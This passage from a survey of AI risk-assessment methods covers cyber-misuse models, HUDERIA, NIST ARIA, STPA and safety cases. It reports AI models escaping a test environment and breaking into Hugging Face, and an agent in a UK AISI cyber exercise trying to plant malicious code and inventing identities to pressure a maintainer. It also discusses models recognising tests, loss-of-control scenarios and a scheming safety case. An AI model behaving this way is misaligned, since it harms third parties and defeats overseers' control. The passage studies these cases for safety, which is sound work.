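This result lets the garden centre do several things that a verdict of "medium risk" would not. If the clerk who used to place the orders overlooked 10% of the changes, the baseline was $4,800 a year, and the agent adds $7,200. If a second signature would halve the share of bad orders that get approved, it would save $6,000 a year, so the owner should pay no more than that for it. The agent's error rate has the widest range, so it is the best thing to investigate. If a trial established that the rate was exactly 25%, the range for the expected loss would narrow to between $6,700 and $17,900. If the manager thinks the total is far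 too high, the owner can ask which line of the table is wrong.

Murray and colleagues point out that a specific prediction is also much easier to refute than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise and no rise appears, its developers have to review their estimates. This advantage depends on reliable records of the damage, which are scarce for most of the AI risks that people worry about.

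The range in the last row describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, and losses in individual years vary much more. With these figures, the garden centre would lose nothing in about 37% of years. In about one year in seven it would have three or more surplus orders, costing roughly $30,000 or more, which is above the top of the range. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their intervals, and that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme losses. They recommend modelling those risks separately.

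A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* raises a more basic objection, to the multiplication itself. The commenter doubts that it teaches much and thinks it might be more informative to ask experts directly what the damage would be, mainly because the factors affect each other. If AI doubles an attacker's chance of success, crime becomes more profitable and more criminals take it up. If their number also doubles, the damage quadruples, and a model with a fixed number of attackers would miss half of it. Murray and colleagues concede that they don't measure this link. Their experts can allow for it when they estimate the number of attackers, but the model includes no check that they did. However, a direct estimate of total damage would contain the same assumption without showing it, so the objection seems to me a better reason to distrust the product than to avoid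 writing the factors down.

### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It compares a world without AI with one where attackers have unrestricted use of the best models of October 2025, and with a hypothetical one where AI can solve every task on the two benchmarks used.

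Estimated risk was higher with 2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose further with the hypothetical AI. The largest increase with 2025 AI was in amateur phishing. The researchers found that AI mostly raised the number of attackers in some scenarios and the chance of success or the damage in others, and that it did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. These differences are evidence against relying on a single capability score, because the same improvement in a model can matter in one scenario and make little difference in another.

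The sizes of the increases deserve much less trust. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they had time for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different specialists. Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

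Even the direction of the result is less certain than "seven of nine" suggests. In the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce risk, the simulated experts thought that current tools might slow skilled attackers down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This alone lowers the mean of a skewed distribution, so some of the apparent reduction comes from the procedure. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since an AI system is helping to estimate the dangers of AI systems. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and offer them for setting priorities and for others to criticize.

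Few other groups have published models of this kind. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) model the risk from self-spreading malicious software. They divide the risk into what attackers can do, what they are willing to do and the damage that would follow, and they too surveyed experts. No test of an AI model could measure attackers' willingness.

### Bayesian networks

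The garden centre's figures assumed that the manager approves half of the bad orders. Suppose that both the agent and the manager do worse in the busy season, which makes up half the year:

| | Busy season | Quiet season | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent overlooks the change | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Manager approves a bad order | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Both happen | 32% | 2% | 17% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 12.5%, but the correct figure is 17%, because the two failures tend to happen at the same time. Using 17% raises the expected loss from $12,000 to about $16,300. Murray and colleagues try to avoid this mistake by asking experts for the probability of each stage given the one before. The correct answer for the manager is 68%, since most bad orders arrive in the busy season, and 25% × 68% is 17%. But the expert would have to work out the 68% without using the model.

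A Bayesian network makes the shared cause explicit. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows run from each node to the nodes it influences. Here, arrows would run from "season" to the agent and the manager. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Evidence about a cause can then update the probabilities of its effects, and vice versa. If the owner learns it is the busy season, the chance of a double failure rises to 32%. If the owner learns only that a bad order got through, the chance that it happened in the busy season is 16/17, or about 94%.

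Murray and colleagues already use simple networks to combine the steps of each scenario. Jackson and colleagues propose a more ambitious use in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Their network would represent the whole system of attackers, AI capabilities and defences, and estimate the probability that a threat has crossed a preset threshold. They see two main advantages. Analysts can change the defences in the model and see the effect, and the result can trigger a specific response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

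However, networks quickly become too large to fill in. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no influences needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Historical data on AI-enabled attacks is sparse, so most of these probabilities would have to come from experts. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it awkward to model attackers and defenders responding to each other. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* acknowledges that a robust network would need many variables, and it leaves open whether to build one extensive network or a separate one for each class of threshold.

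More detail does not always improve a model. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that complex models were worth building with so little data, because detail can make a model seem more accurate than it is. The participants favoured comparing the results of several imperfect models. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but agree on which of three safeguards helps most, which is what someone choosing a safeguard needs to know.

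### Bands and recorded assumptions

Probabilistic risk assessment is the nuclear industry's term for breaking an accident into events and estimating the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) presents a version for AI that requires less precision than the two approaches above.

Murray and colleagues start with a small set of attacks, many of which have happened before. Wisakanto and colleagues instead have assessors work through a catalogue of a system's features, in four groups: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, the assessors ask what harm could come from the system being good at something, and what harm from it being bad at it. They then trace paths forward from the feature to possible harms, and backward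 from harms to the features that would enable them. This makes them less likely to overlook a new kind of danger, although Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

For likelihood, the framework suggests another product:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors place their likelihood estimates in broad bands, each covering orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact probabilities. They combine the likelihood band with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and read the result from a ten-level risk matrix. They also record the assumptions and uncertainties behind each estimate.

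Bands express rough knowledge without overstating its precision. The garden centre's range of $2,300 to $27,400 falls across two bands, $1,000 to $10,000 and $10,000 to $100,000, so a precise mean of $12,000 suggests more knowledge than the owner has. But bands are too coarse for some uses of quantification, such as comparing safeguards. The second signature would reduce the expected loss from $12,000 to $6,000 and move it into a lower band. A safeguard that reduced a loss from $90,000 to $12,000 would save 13 times as much but leave the band unchanged, so anyone who ranked the two safeguards by their effect on the band would choose the wrong one. The written assumptions help because a reader can use them to reconstruct the estimate, and they are probably the part of the framework that other methods should copy first.

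### Keeping the parts with the total

All these models include much of the context that a benchmark score lacks. A scenario in the cyber study specifies the attacker, the kind of organisation targeted and the stages the attacker must complete. The strength of the target's defences affects the probability of each stage.

The cyber models still leave out some context. They don't represent in any detail how defenders would react to better attacks, for example by using AI themselves. They assume that attackers can get around an AI developer's safeguards, so better safeguards would not lower the estimates. They also measure all harm in dollars, although Murray and colleagues recognise that cyberattacks can cause psychological harm, physical harm and deaths. Murray and colleagues suggest ways to add defences and safeguards in later versions, for instance by multiplying by the probability that an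 attacker gains access to the AI model's dangerous capabilities.

Quoting only the total leaves out much more context. A garden centre owner who hears "$12,000 a year" does not learn that the manager's approval is a weak point, or that the agent's error rate is mostly guesswork. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware, the mean, which would probably be the headline figure, was higher than more than three quarters of the simulated results.

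Murray and colleagues had to define their nine scenarios narrowly to be able to estimate them, and they say that the sum of the scenarios is not the total risk from AI-enabled cybercrime. Jackson and colleagues regard many current risk models as lower bounds for this reason. A regulator who compared the sum with a limit on all cyber risk could approve an AI model that exceeds the limit.

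## The case for assessing AI systems in their setting

The cybercrime risk models include a lot of context, but the modellers chose it when they decided which attackers, targets and losses to count, before they asked anyone for estimates. Another group of critics would first learn about the people a system will affect and the organisation that will run it, and then decide what to measure. They hold that an AI model has no fixed amount of risk, because risk arises when a system is used among particular people.

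### Harm without a faulty part

Suppose a city's schools use an AI system to predict which pupils will soon drop out. The attendance register counts hospital appointments as absences. The AI system has learned, correctly, that pupils who miss many days often drop out, so it flags a girl who spends two days a week on dialysis. The office software then sends her parents the letter that every flagged family gets, which threatens a fine. Separate tests of the register, the AI system and the office software would find no fault, because each works as its makers intended and the harm comes from how the schools connected them.

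Researchers have few measures for harms of this kind. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical qualities from 257 computing papers and sorts them by the part of the system each one assesses. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between users and output, with some measures assessing more than one part. Nearly all measures of trust assess users, but 87.5% of fairness measures assess the model or its output. These figures describe what researchers can measure and don't show that more measures of interaction would uncover more harm.

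In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that if people think of risk as something inside a model, they will leave managing it to the companies that build models and pay less attention to the rights of those who get hurt. One of their examples is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. News reports described a "rogue" agent. The independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope but listed several human design decisions that had contributed to the incident.

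Supporters of testing models can fairly reply that one model may serve thousands of businesses, and that a fix by its developer reaches all of them, whereas few could afford their own investigation. Assessment in the setting of use also needs the user to cooperate, as a school board would by explaining how its registers and letters work. A fraudster won't cooperate, so for deliberate misuse the developer may be the only party able to test anything beforehand. The case for starting with the setting is therefore strongest where an organisation openly uses AI on people who have little say in the matter.

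### The Council of Europe's method

The best-developed method for such cases is HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024 as voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies. It has four elements: a context-based risk analysis, consultation with those affected, a detailed impact assessment, and a plan to reduce the harms.

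The context-based risk analysis (COBRA) has four steps. The team first writes down the system's purpose, where it will operate, what data it will use, how much people will supervise it and whom it could affect. It then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely. These can come from the area of application, such as a history of discrimination, from the system's design, or from how the organisation will deploy it. At this step, the schools' team should notice that the register counts hospital visits as absences and that nobody reads the letters before they go out.

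In the third step, the team lists possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and estimates four things about each:

- scale, or how serious the harm would be
- scope, or how many people it would affect and for how long
- reversibility, or how far anyone could restore those people to their earlier position
- probability

The last step is triage. If the effects are insignificant or unlikely, the team can stop. If serious effects are possible, it goes on to the other elements, unless it decides that nobody should build or use the system. To help with that decision, the team considers a list of "zero questions", including whether AI suits the problem and whether existing methods would work better. The schools might find that a teacher who phones absent pupils' families does just as well, which they couldn't learn from a benchmark that only helps them choose between two AI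 systems.

If the system warrants consultation, the team next identifies the groups affected, considers what its members might overlook because of their backgrounds, and chooses how to involve people. In the impact assessment, the team works out how each harm could occur and re-estimates the four variables, using what it has heard. The final plan includes both prevention and remedies for people who are harmed, and the team reviews it as the system and its surroundings change.

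Keeping the variables separate preserves information that would be lost in combining them into an expected loss. For example, the schools could wrongly threaten 1,000 families with a fine, or could contribute to a court's decision to remove one child from her parents. An apology would repair most of the harm from the threats, but nothing could fully reverse the harm from the removal. The Council of Europe suggests that any method of combining the variables should account for both grave harms to a few people and mild harms to many.

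HUDERIA leaves the choice of that method to its users, who may calculate, use a risk matrix or rely on judgement. This makes it adaptable, but two teams could follow the guidance, assess the same system and report different levels of risk. An education ministry would have to impose a common procedure before it could rank 50 school districts by their reports.

The findings also depend on whom the team consults. If the schools speak only to the parents' association, they may never hear about dialysis. The Council of Europe advises teams to seek out people who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable or have little influence over the system. But consultation is optional, and these people are often the hardest and most expensive to reach. The method is also new. The committee adopted it before its supporting lists of risk factors existed, and the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model*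 (2026) dates the lists' approval to February 2026.

### Fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act contains a similar but shorter procedure. Some organisations, mainly public bodies and providers of public services, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using certain high-risk systems. They describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, and which groups it is likely to affect. They also describe the specific harms those groups could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

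An assessment covers a particular use of a system, so two school districts that buy the same software should produce different assessments. A district whose staff read each letter before sending it would report a different risk from one that sends letters automatically. Each assessment would draw on the developer's information about accuracy and known faults, much as a quantitative risk model uses benchmark scores.

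The weakness is that organisations assess themselves. The required contents do not include consultation with affected people, and an official could complete every entry in good faith at a desk without finding out how the register works. Few people will compare the documents' predictions of harm with what happened unless complaints or later monitoring give them a reason to.

### Starting from a harm

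HUDERIA and the EU's procedure both begin with a system that somebody plans to use. Some researchers recommend beginning instead with a harm and mapping everything that contributes to it, including people, organisations and laws as well as software. They would then look for points where someone could interrupt the harm, and ask who is best placed to act at each. They criticise model testing on the grounds that several parties can each reduce the hazard in their own component without much reducing the harm.

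They apply this to image-based sexual abuse, which means making or sharing intimate images of someone without consent. The images may be real or AI-generated. US companies and lawmakers have already acted at several points:

| Point of intervention | What companies or lawmakers did |
|---|---|
| Training data | Developers and data suppliers promised to keep abusive images out, and developers promised to remove all nude images for some models |
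| Model outputs | Developers promised repeated stress tests |
| Software for making fakes | GitHub, which hosts computer code, promised to prohibit its sharing |
| Payments | Payment companies promised to help cut off businesses that sell or publish the images |
| Search | Microsoft promised to try removing copies of images that survivors had reported |
| Publication | The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 penalises people who publish the images and makes platforms remove them on notice |

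The companies made these promises in response to a White House appeal in 2024. A test of how often an image generator produces forbidden pictures covers only the second row. It doesn't cover an ex-partner sharing a real photograph, because that involves no AI model.

The map also helps to allocate the work. In 2009, the regulatory scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal proposed four qualities to look for in those who do such work: independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. A data supplier has the operational capacity to filter a dataset once for every developer who later trains on it, but it may not know which pictures victims have reported. StopNCII, a non-profit service that works with victims, keeps a database for identifying those pictures. Filtering therefore works best if the two cooperate.

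However, a map doesn't show how much abuse each intervention prevents. A government with the resources to enforce only one row of the table would need at least a rough estimate, and would then face the same problems as other attempts to quantify risk. With six points of intervention, each company can also blame those at the other five. Assigning specific duties, as the 2025 law does for platforms, reduces that problem more than a voluntary promise can.

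### Three kinds of test in one programme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests AI applications with people in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, whereas an impact assessment or a map can rely on documents and interviews alone. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe the programme's pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. In model testing, an application receives a fixed set of prompts; in red teaming, people try to make it break its rules; and in field testing, people use it for an everyday purpose.

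NIST chose harmless tasks to stand in for serious ones. A television guide had to discuss a series without revealing the plot, to represent protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, to represent the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. A travel planner had to avoid confident falsehoods, and NIST suggested that red teamers try to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. These tasks protect the testers, but they reproduce only part of a real setting. A viewer who learns how a series ends loses little, and may react quite differently from a patient whose records have leaked.

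After each session, testers answered questions about the application, and annotators labelled the dialogue. NIST combines the answers in its Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, call the structure a measurement tree, because each score summarises the scores below it:

1. Individual answers and labels go on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier.
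2. Assessors summarise all the responses to each question.
3. They combine the questions into one score from testers and one from annotators. (Model testing has only the annotators' score.)
4. They average those two scores for each kind of test.
5. The highest of the three results becomes the overall score.

For the travel planner, red teamers' answers gave 2.24 and annotators' labels 3.52. The average is 2.88, which was also the overall score because the other two kinds of test gave lower figures. NIST (2025) published results for three of the applications:

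| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall score** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

Each application got its worst score from a different kind of test. The travel planner and the television guide looked less risky with fixed prompts than in sessions with people, as advocates of testing in context would expect. The meal planner looked riskier with fixed prompts. Its eight listed prompts included requests for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease. Greenberg and colleagues think users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may be unlike real requests. They caution that the high scores came from small samples.

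The pilot is therefore evidence that the three kinds of test pick up different problems, and that tests with people do not always find more problems than tests with prompts. It does not establish which test was right, because nobody had an independent list of the applications' faults. To find out whether contextual assessment detects harms that ordinary metrics miss, researchers would have to plant known faults, or track applications in real use and compare later harms with what each method had found.

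The overall scores look less like measures of danger when broken into their components. In field testing, users gave the television guide 5.00 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, but 0.0 for revealing spoilers. Annotators did find rule violations in those sessions, so the users may have missed some. Even so, much of the application's overall score of 4.29 reflects user dissatisfaction. The score also depends on NIST's decision to use the median of the users' five question scores. Had it used the mean, the field-testing result would have been about 3.46, and the overall score would have fallen to 3.55, with red teaming as the worst category.

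Another oddity is that annotators' scores for superfluous information were almost identical across the three applications, at 4.69 in red teaming and 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. All three may have been equally wordy, but the scores may also reflect the annotators more than the applications. Two people made only 65 annotations in the category that includes this question, out of 1,582 in the whole pilot.

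Readers can see all this because NIST published the branches along with the total, which is an advantage over a single benchmark score. But the method takes a lot of labor. The three published trees needed 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and expert labels on 196 sessions, even though the chatbots had modest tasks. NIST published the design in 2024 and the results in November 2025, by which time a developer could easily have replaced the model under test. NIST also warns against comparing the three overall scores, because each comes from a different application and task. Greenberg and colleagues add that CoRIx does not yet include measurement uncertainty, so it is better suited to describing a system than to ranking it against others.

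### Adjusting a score for its use

The 2022 proposal by Piorkowski and colleagues to weight standard test results by use is a cheaper compromise. Here is how it could work for two invented assistants, with risks scored from 0 to 10:

| | Assistant P | Assistant Q |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of wrong answers | 2 | 5 |
| Risk of leaking personal data | 6 | 2 |
| Score as a museum guide (weights 0.9 and 0.1) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
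| Score at a divorce lawyer's reception (weights 0.3 and 0.7) | 4.8 | 2.9 |

The museum should choose P and the lawyer should choose Q, and neither needs new tests. On a plain average, P would score 4 and Q would score 3.5, which would mislead the museum.

The compromise loses some advantages of standard scores. Piorkowski and colleagues also want a metric to give the same result whoever applies it, which is hard to guarantee when each customer picks the weights. The museum's 2.4 and the lawyer's 2.9 can't be compared, because they are weighted differently. Weighting also can't account for anything the tests didn't measure, such as how many leaks the lawyer's receptionist would catch by reading each reply before sending it.

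NIST has since moved in this direction. All CoRIx questions had equal weight in the pilot, but NIST intends to explore unequal weights. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, later versions will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. After the pilot, NIST published a manual in September 2026 on the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation.

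The TEVV-Athlon framework, a draft that NIST (2026) opened for comment in August, goes further than reweighting. UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments around their own systems' risks and goals. An organisation that does this will probably learn more about its own use of AI than from an adjusted score, but outsiders will find it harder to compare its results with those of other organisations.

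### Replaying an incident

Investigators can test some claims about how context affects an AI system's behavior by repeating an episode with one detail changed. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this after an incident in July 2026. It had set AI agents a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off.

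UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 79 runs of other models (1%). The pooled rate of 8% is not close to the rate for either group. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and invented false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A score for the exercise, which records whether an agent retrieved the data, would not have included any of these actions.

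The setting affected the outcome. Without internet access, the agent could not have reached the maintainer, and a less careful maintainer might have accepted the code. It is harder to tell whether the setting also explains the agent's conduct. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often described the people it targeted as part of the simulation. If that mistaken belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them.

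UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often in simulated replays. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

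These replays are evidence against the strongest version of the contextual view, which holds that a model has no risk of its own to measure. The model still tended to attack after the investigators changed a fact in a way that would have stopped most people. Testing the model was the right way to find this out, and a questionnaire about the deployment would probably have missed it.

The replays were simulations too, so they had a contextual problem of their own. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were being tested, so their lower rate may not carry over to real work. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This advice is sensible for attacks that do occur, but it doesn't help evaluators judge how reassuring good behaviour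 is when a model recognises a test.

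## The case for scenarios and structured safety arguments

HUDERIA and similar procedures guide assessors in what to find out about an AI system, but leave open how to combine the findings. One option is to keep them separate. Safety engineers have established methods for tracing how a harm could occur and for explaining why a system is safe enough, and these methods keep each step open to inspection. Supporters of these methods argue that decision-makers can act on the steps directly, for example by blocking one, and that a total score would hide the steps without helping anyone choose. The risk models of Murray and colleagues also start from scenarios, but most of the methods below don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

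### System-theoretic process analysis

Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find out how a system could cause harm even if none of its parts breaks. They treat safety as a matter of control. People and machines give orders and receive reports on the results, and either the orders or the reports can go wrong. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) divides the analysis into four steps.

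An online clothes shop, invented for this example, has an AI agent that answers customers' messages and can order refunds. The agent may refund up to $100 by itself, and staff must approve anything larger. In STPA, analysts first list the losses that the shop wants to avoid: paying refunds it doesn't owe, failing to pay refunds it does owe, and showing one customer's data to another. They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the shop can refund a return before the goods arrive. Reversing this hazard gives a safety constraint, that the shop must not pay until the goods arrive. Another constraint covers what to do if the shop pays early anyway, such as freezing the customer's other refunds until the parcel arrives.

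Second, the analysts draw a diagram of who directs what. At this shop, the manager sets the refund rules, the agent sends orders to the payment system, and staff approve large refunds and can switch the agent off. Reports travel in the other direction. The courier's software reports returned parcels to the agent, and the payment log shows staff what the agent has paid. For each person or program that gives orders, the analysts write down what information it acts on and how it decides.

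In the third step, the analysts take each order in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the agent's order to pay a refund, these might be:

| Type of unsafe order | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A customer returns a faulty coat and gets no refund |
| Given when it should not be | The agent refunds a coat that the customer kept |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent refunds a coat before it reaches the warehouse |
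| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent keeps refunding a recalled coat after the recall ends |

The last step is to work out what could cause each unsafe result. Analysts look for four kinds of cause, and for the early refund they might find one of each:

- The agent has correct information and decides badly, because its instructions put fast replies ahead of checking returns.
- The agent has wrong information, because the courier's software marks a parcel as "returned" when the customer prints the label.
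- The agent gives the right order, to pay on Friday after the parcel is due, but the payment system drops the date and pays at once.
- The payment system accepts an order to cancel, but the bank has already sent the money.

The printed label, like the schools' attendance register, causes trouble even though nothing is broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the ability to reveal such cases as a strength of the method. The shop can make the payment system wait for a scan at the warehouse door, so it doesn't need to know how often the label misleads the agent.

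*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns the results of an STPA into rules that software can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent's email to colleagues about moving the meeting reveals the reason. The researchers started with what each person values, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for the colleagues. They used these values to identify losses, then derived requirements and finally two exact rules. No email may contain details private from its recipient, and the agent must email each attendee once after every change to an event. Software outside the agent would check each action and block it, require it, allow it or ask the user.

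Doshi and colleagues tried this on a formal model of the agent, with a program that checked every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. Where even one leak is unacceptable, this result is better than a low failure rate, because a persistent attacker may need only one success. But the result holds only for the model, and it depends on someone having labelled private data as private. They had not yet built the software for real agents. They also limit the approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do anything.

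### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a harder case, an AI agent that writes code inside the company that develops it. Their concern was loss of control, where people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They modeled a generic company from public documents and assumed it had the safeguards leading developers describe, including monitoring and human code review. The analysis covered six losses, eight hazards and seven kinds of control action, such as an engineer changing the agent's permissions. A language model helped generate about 250 loss scenarios, and a second instance of the model grouped them into about 30.

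One finding concerns the order to shut the agent down. The safety team may give this order correctly but too late, because a warning sits in a queue or because company procedure is slow. Tests of the model would not reveal this. Two related methods pointed to similar weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that takes place after an agent's session ends, so a warning about some code may arrive after a colleague has already accepted it. Published safety policies also name someone who can widen a model's use before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. (The companies may have such a person and not say so.)

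The researchers did not confirm any of these weaknesses at a real company, so the results are a list of things to check. They expect other analysts with the same documents to draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They also acknowledge that a language model can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines that problem by applying STPA to AI-assisted hazard-analysis tools. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors.

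### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

STPA produces a list of ways to fail. Someone still has to decide whether the clothes shop has dealt with them well enough to switch the agent on, and a safety case sets out the reasons. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define its three main parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Safety engineers also record doubts, or "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might fail. A small part of the shop's case could look like this:

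| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No customer receives more than $100 a day without staff approval |
| Argument | The payment system enforces the limit and the agent can't change the payment system, so the limit holds whatever the agent does |
| Evidence | A review of the payment system's code, and 300 test orders above the limit, all refused |
| Resolved doubt | The agent could split a $300 refund into three payments, so the shop changed a limit on each payment into a limit on each day |
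| Open doubt | One customer could use several accounts, and nobody has tested this |

A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the line that seems wrong. Answering the first doubt also made the system safer, because the shop had to change the limit to do so.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves, using a fragment of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The conclusion depended on all seven parts of the fragment being true. If the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. Since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95, a modest 95% overall requires 99.3% in every part. They doubted that anyone could justify such confidence in judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more parts. An argument with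 several separate routes to the same conclusion might support higher confidence. They still recommend trying to estimate the numbers, because doing so can improve the case.

Outsiders have tested whether a written argument makes mistakes easier to find. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for the claim that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company argued that to do this a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its situation, and that tests showed Gemini did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes what six reviewers found after working on the case about one day a week for three months.

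Reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini concluded that the company had not established that a model would need stealth to cause severe harm. The company supported this premise mainly with a short analogy to human employees. Severe harm can occur without stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody had hidden anything, but ordinary controls still failed to prevent the loss. The reviewers also couldn't tell what counted as severe harm, whether "the model" included its tools, or whether the company had used the safety case when it decided to release Gemini.

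The reviewers could find the weak premise because Google DeepMind had written it down, which publishing only the test scores would not have required. But the review took about four person-months, even though the reviewers considered the case unusually explicit.

Safety cases can also become a formality. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of the AI work on safety cases for focusing on justifications that developers write after building a system. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and change the design in response, as the clothes shop did with its daily limit. Aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case without this connection to design risks being "paper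 safety", a document that only rubber-stamps a decision.

Language models increase this danger because they can write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever approves a system should have to show that they can explain the case, use it to reason and predict, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers applied the proposal to a fictional robotics company and designed tests of understanding, but have not yet tried the tests on decision-makers.

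Another difficulty is that AI systems change after approval. Lee and colleagues point out that a business often depends on a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice. Test results for the old version may not hold for the new one, even though the safety case still cites them.

### Consequences that nobody adds up

*R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design; Srivastava, 2026) combines several of these ideas in one record for each AI system. Assessors list possible consequences in 12 categories, including physical safety, privacy, money and dignity. For each, they note who would suffer, how badly, how widely and for how long, and whether anyone could undo the harm. They don't convert the categories into a common unit or add them up, so a financial saving can't cancel out a breach of privacy. Stricter rules apply to any consequence that is severe or irreversible,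 even if a safeguard makes it unlikely.

Each claim about the system then gets one of four statuses: supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A claim with too little evidence is unresolved, and assessors may not treat it as safe. For a failure rate, they set a limit before testing and mark the claim as supported only if the upper end of the confidence interval is within the limit. When n independent trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is

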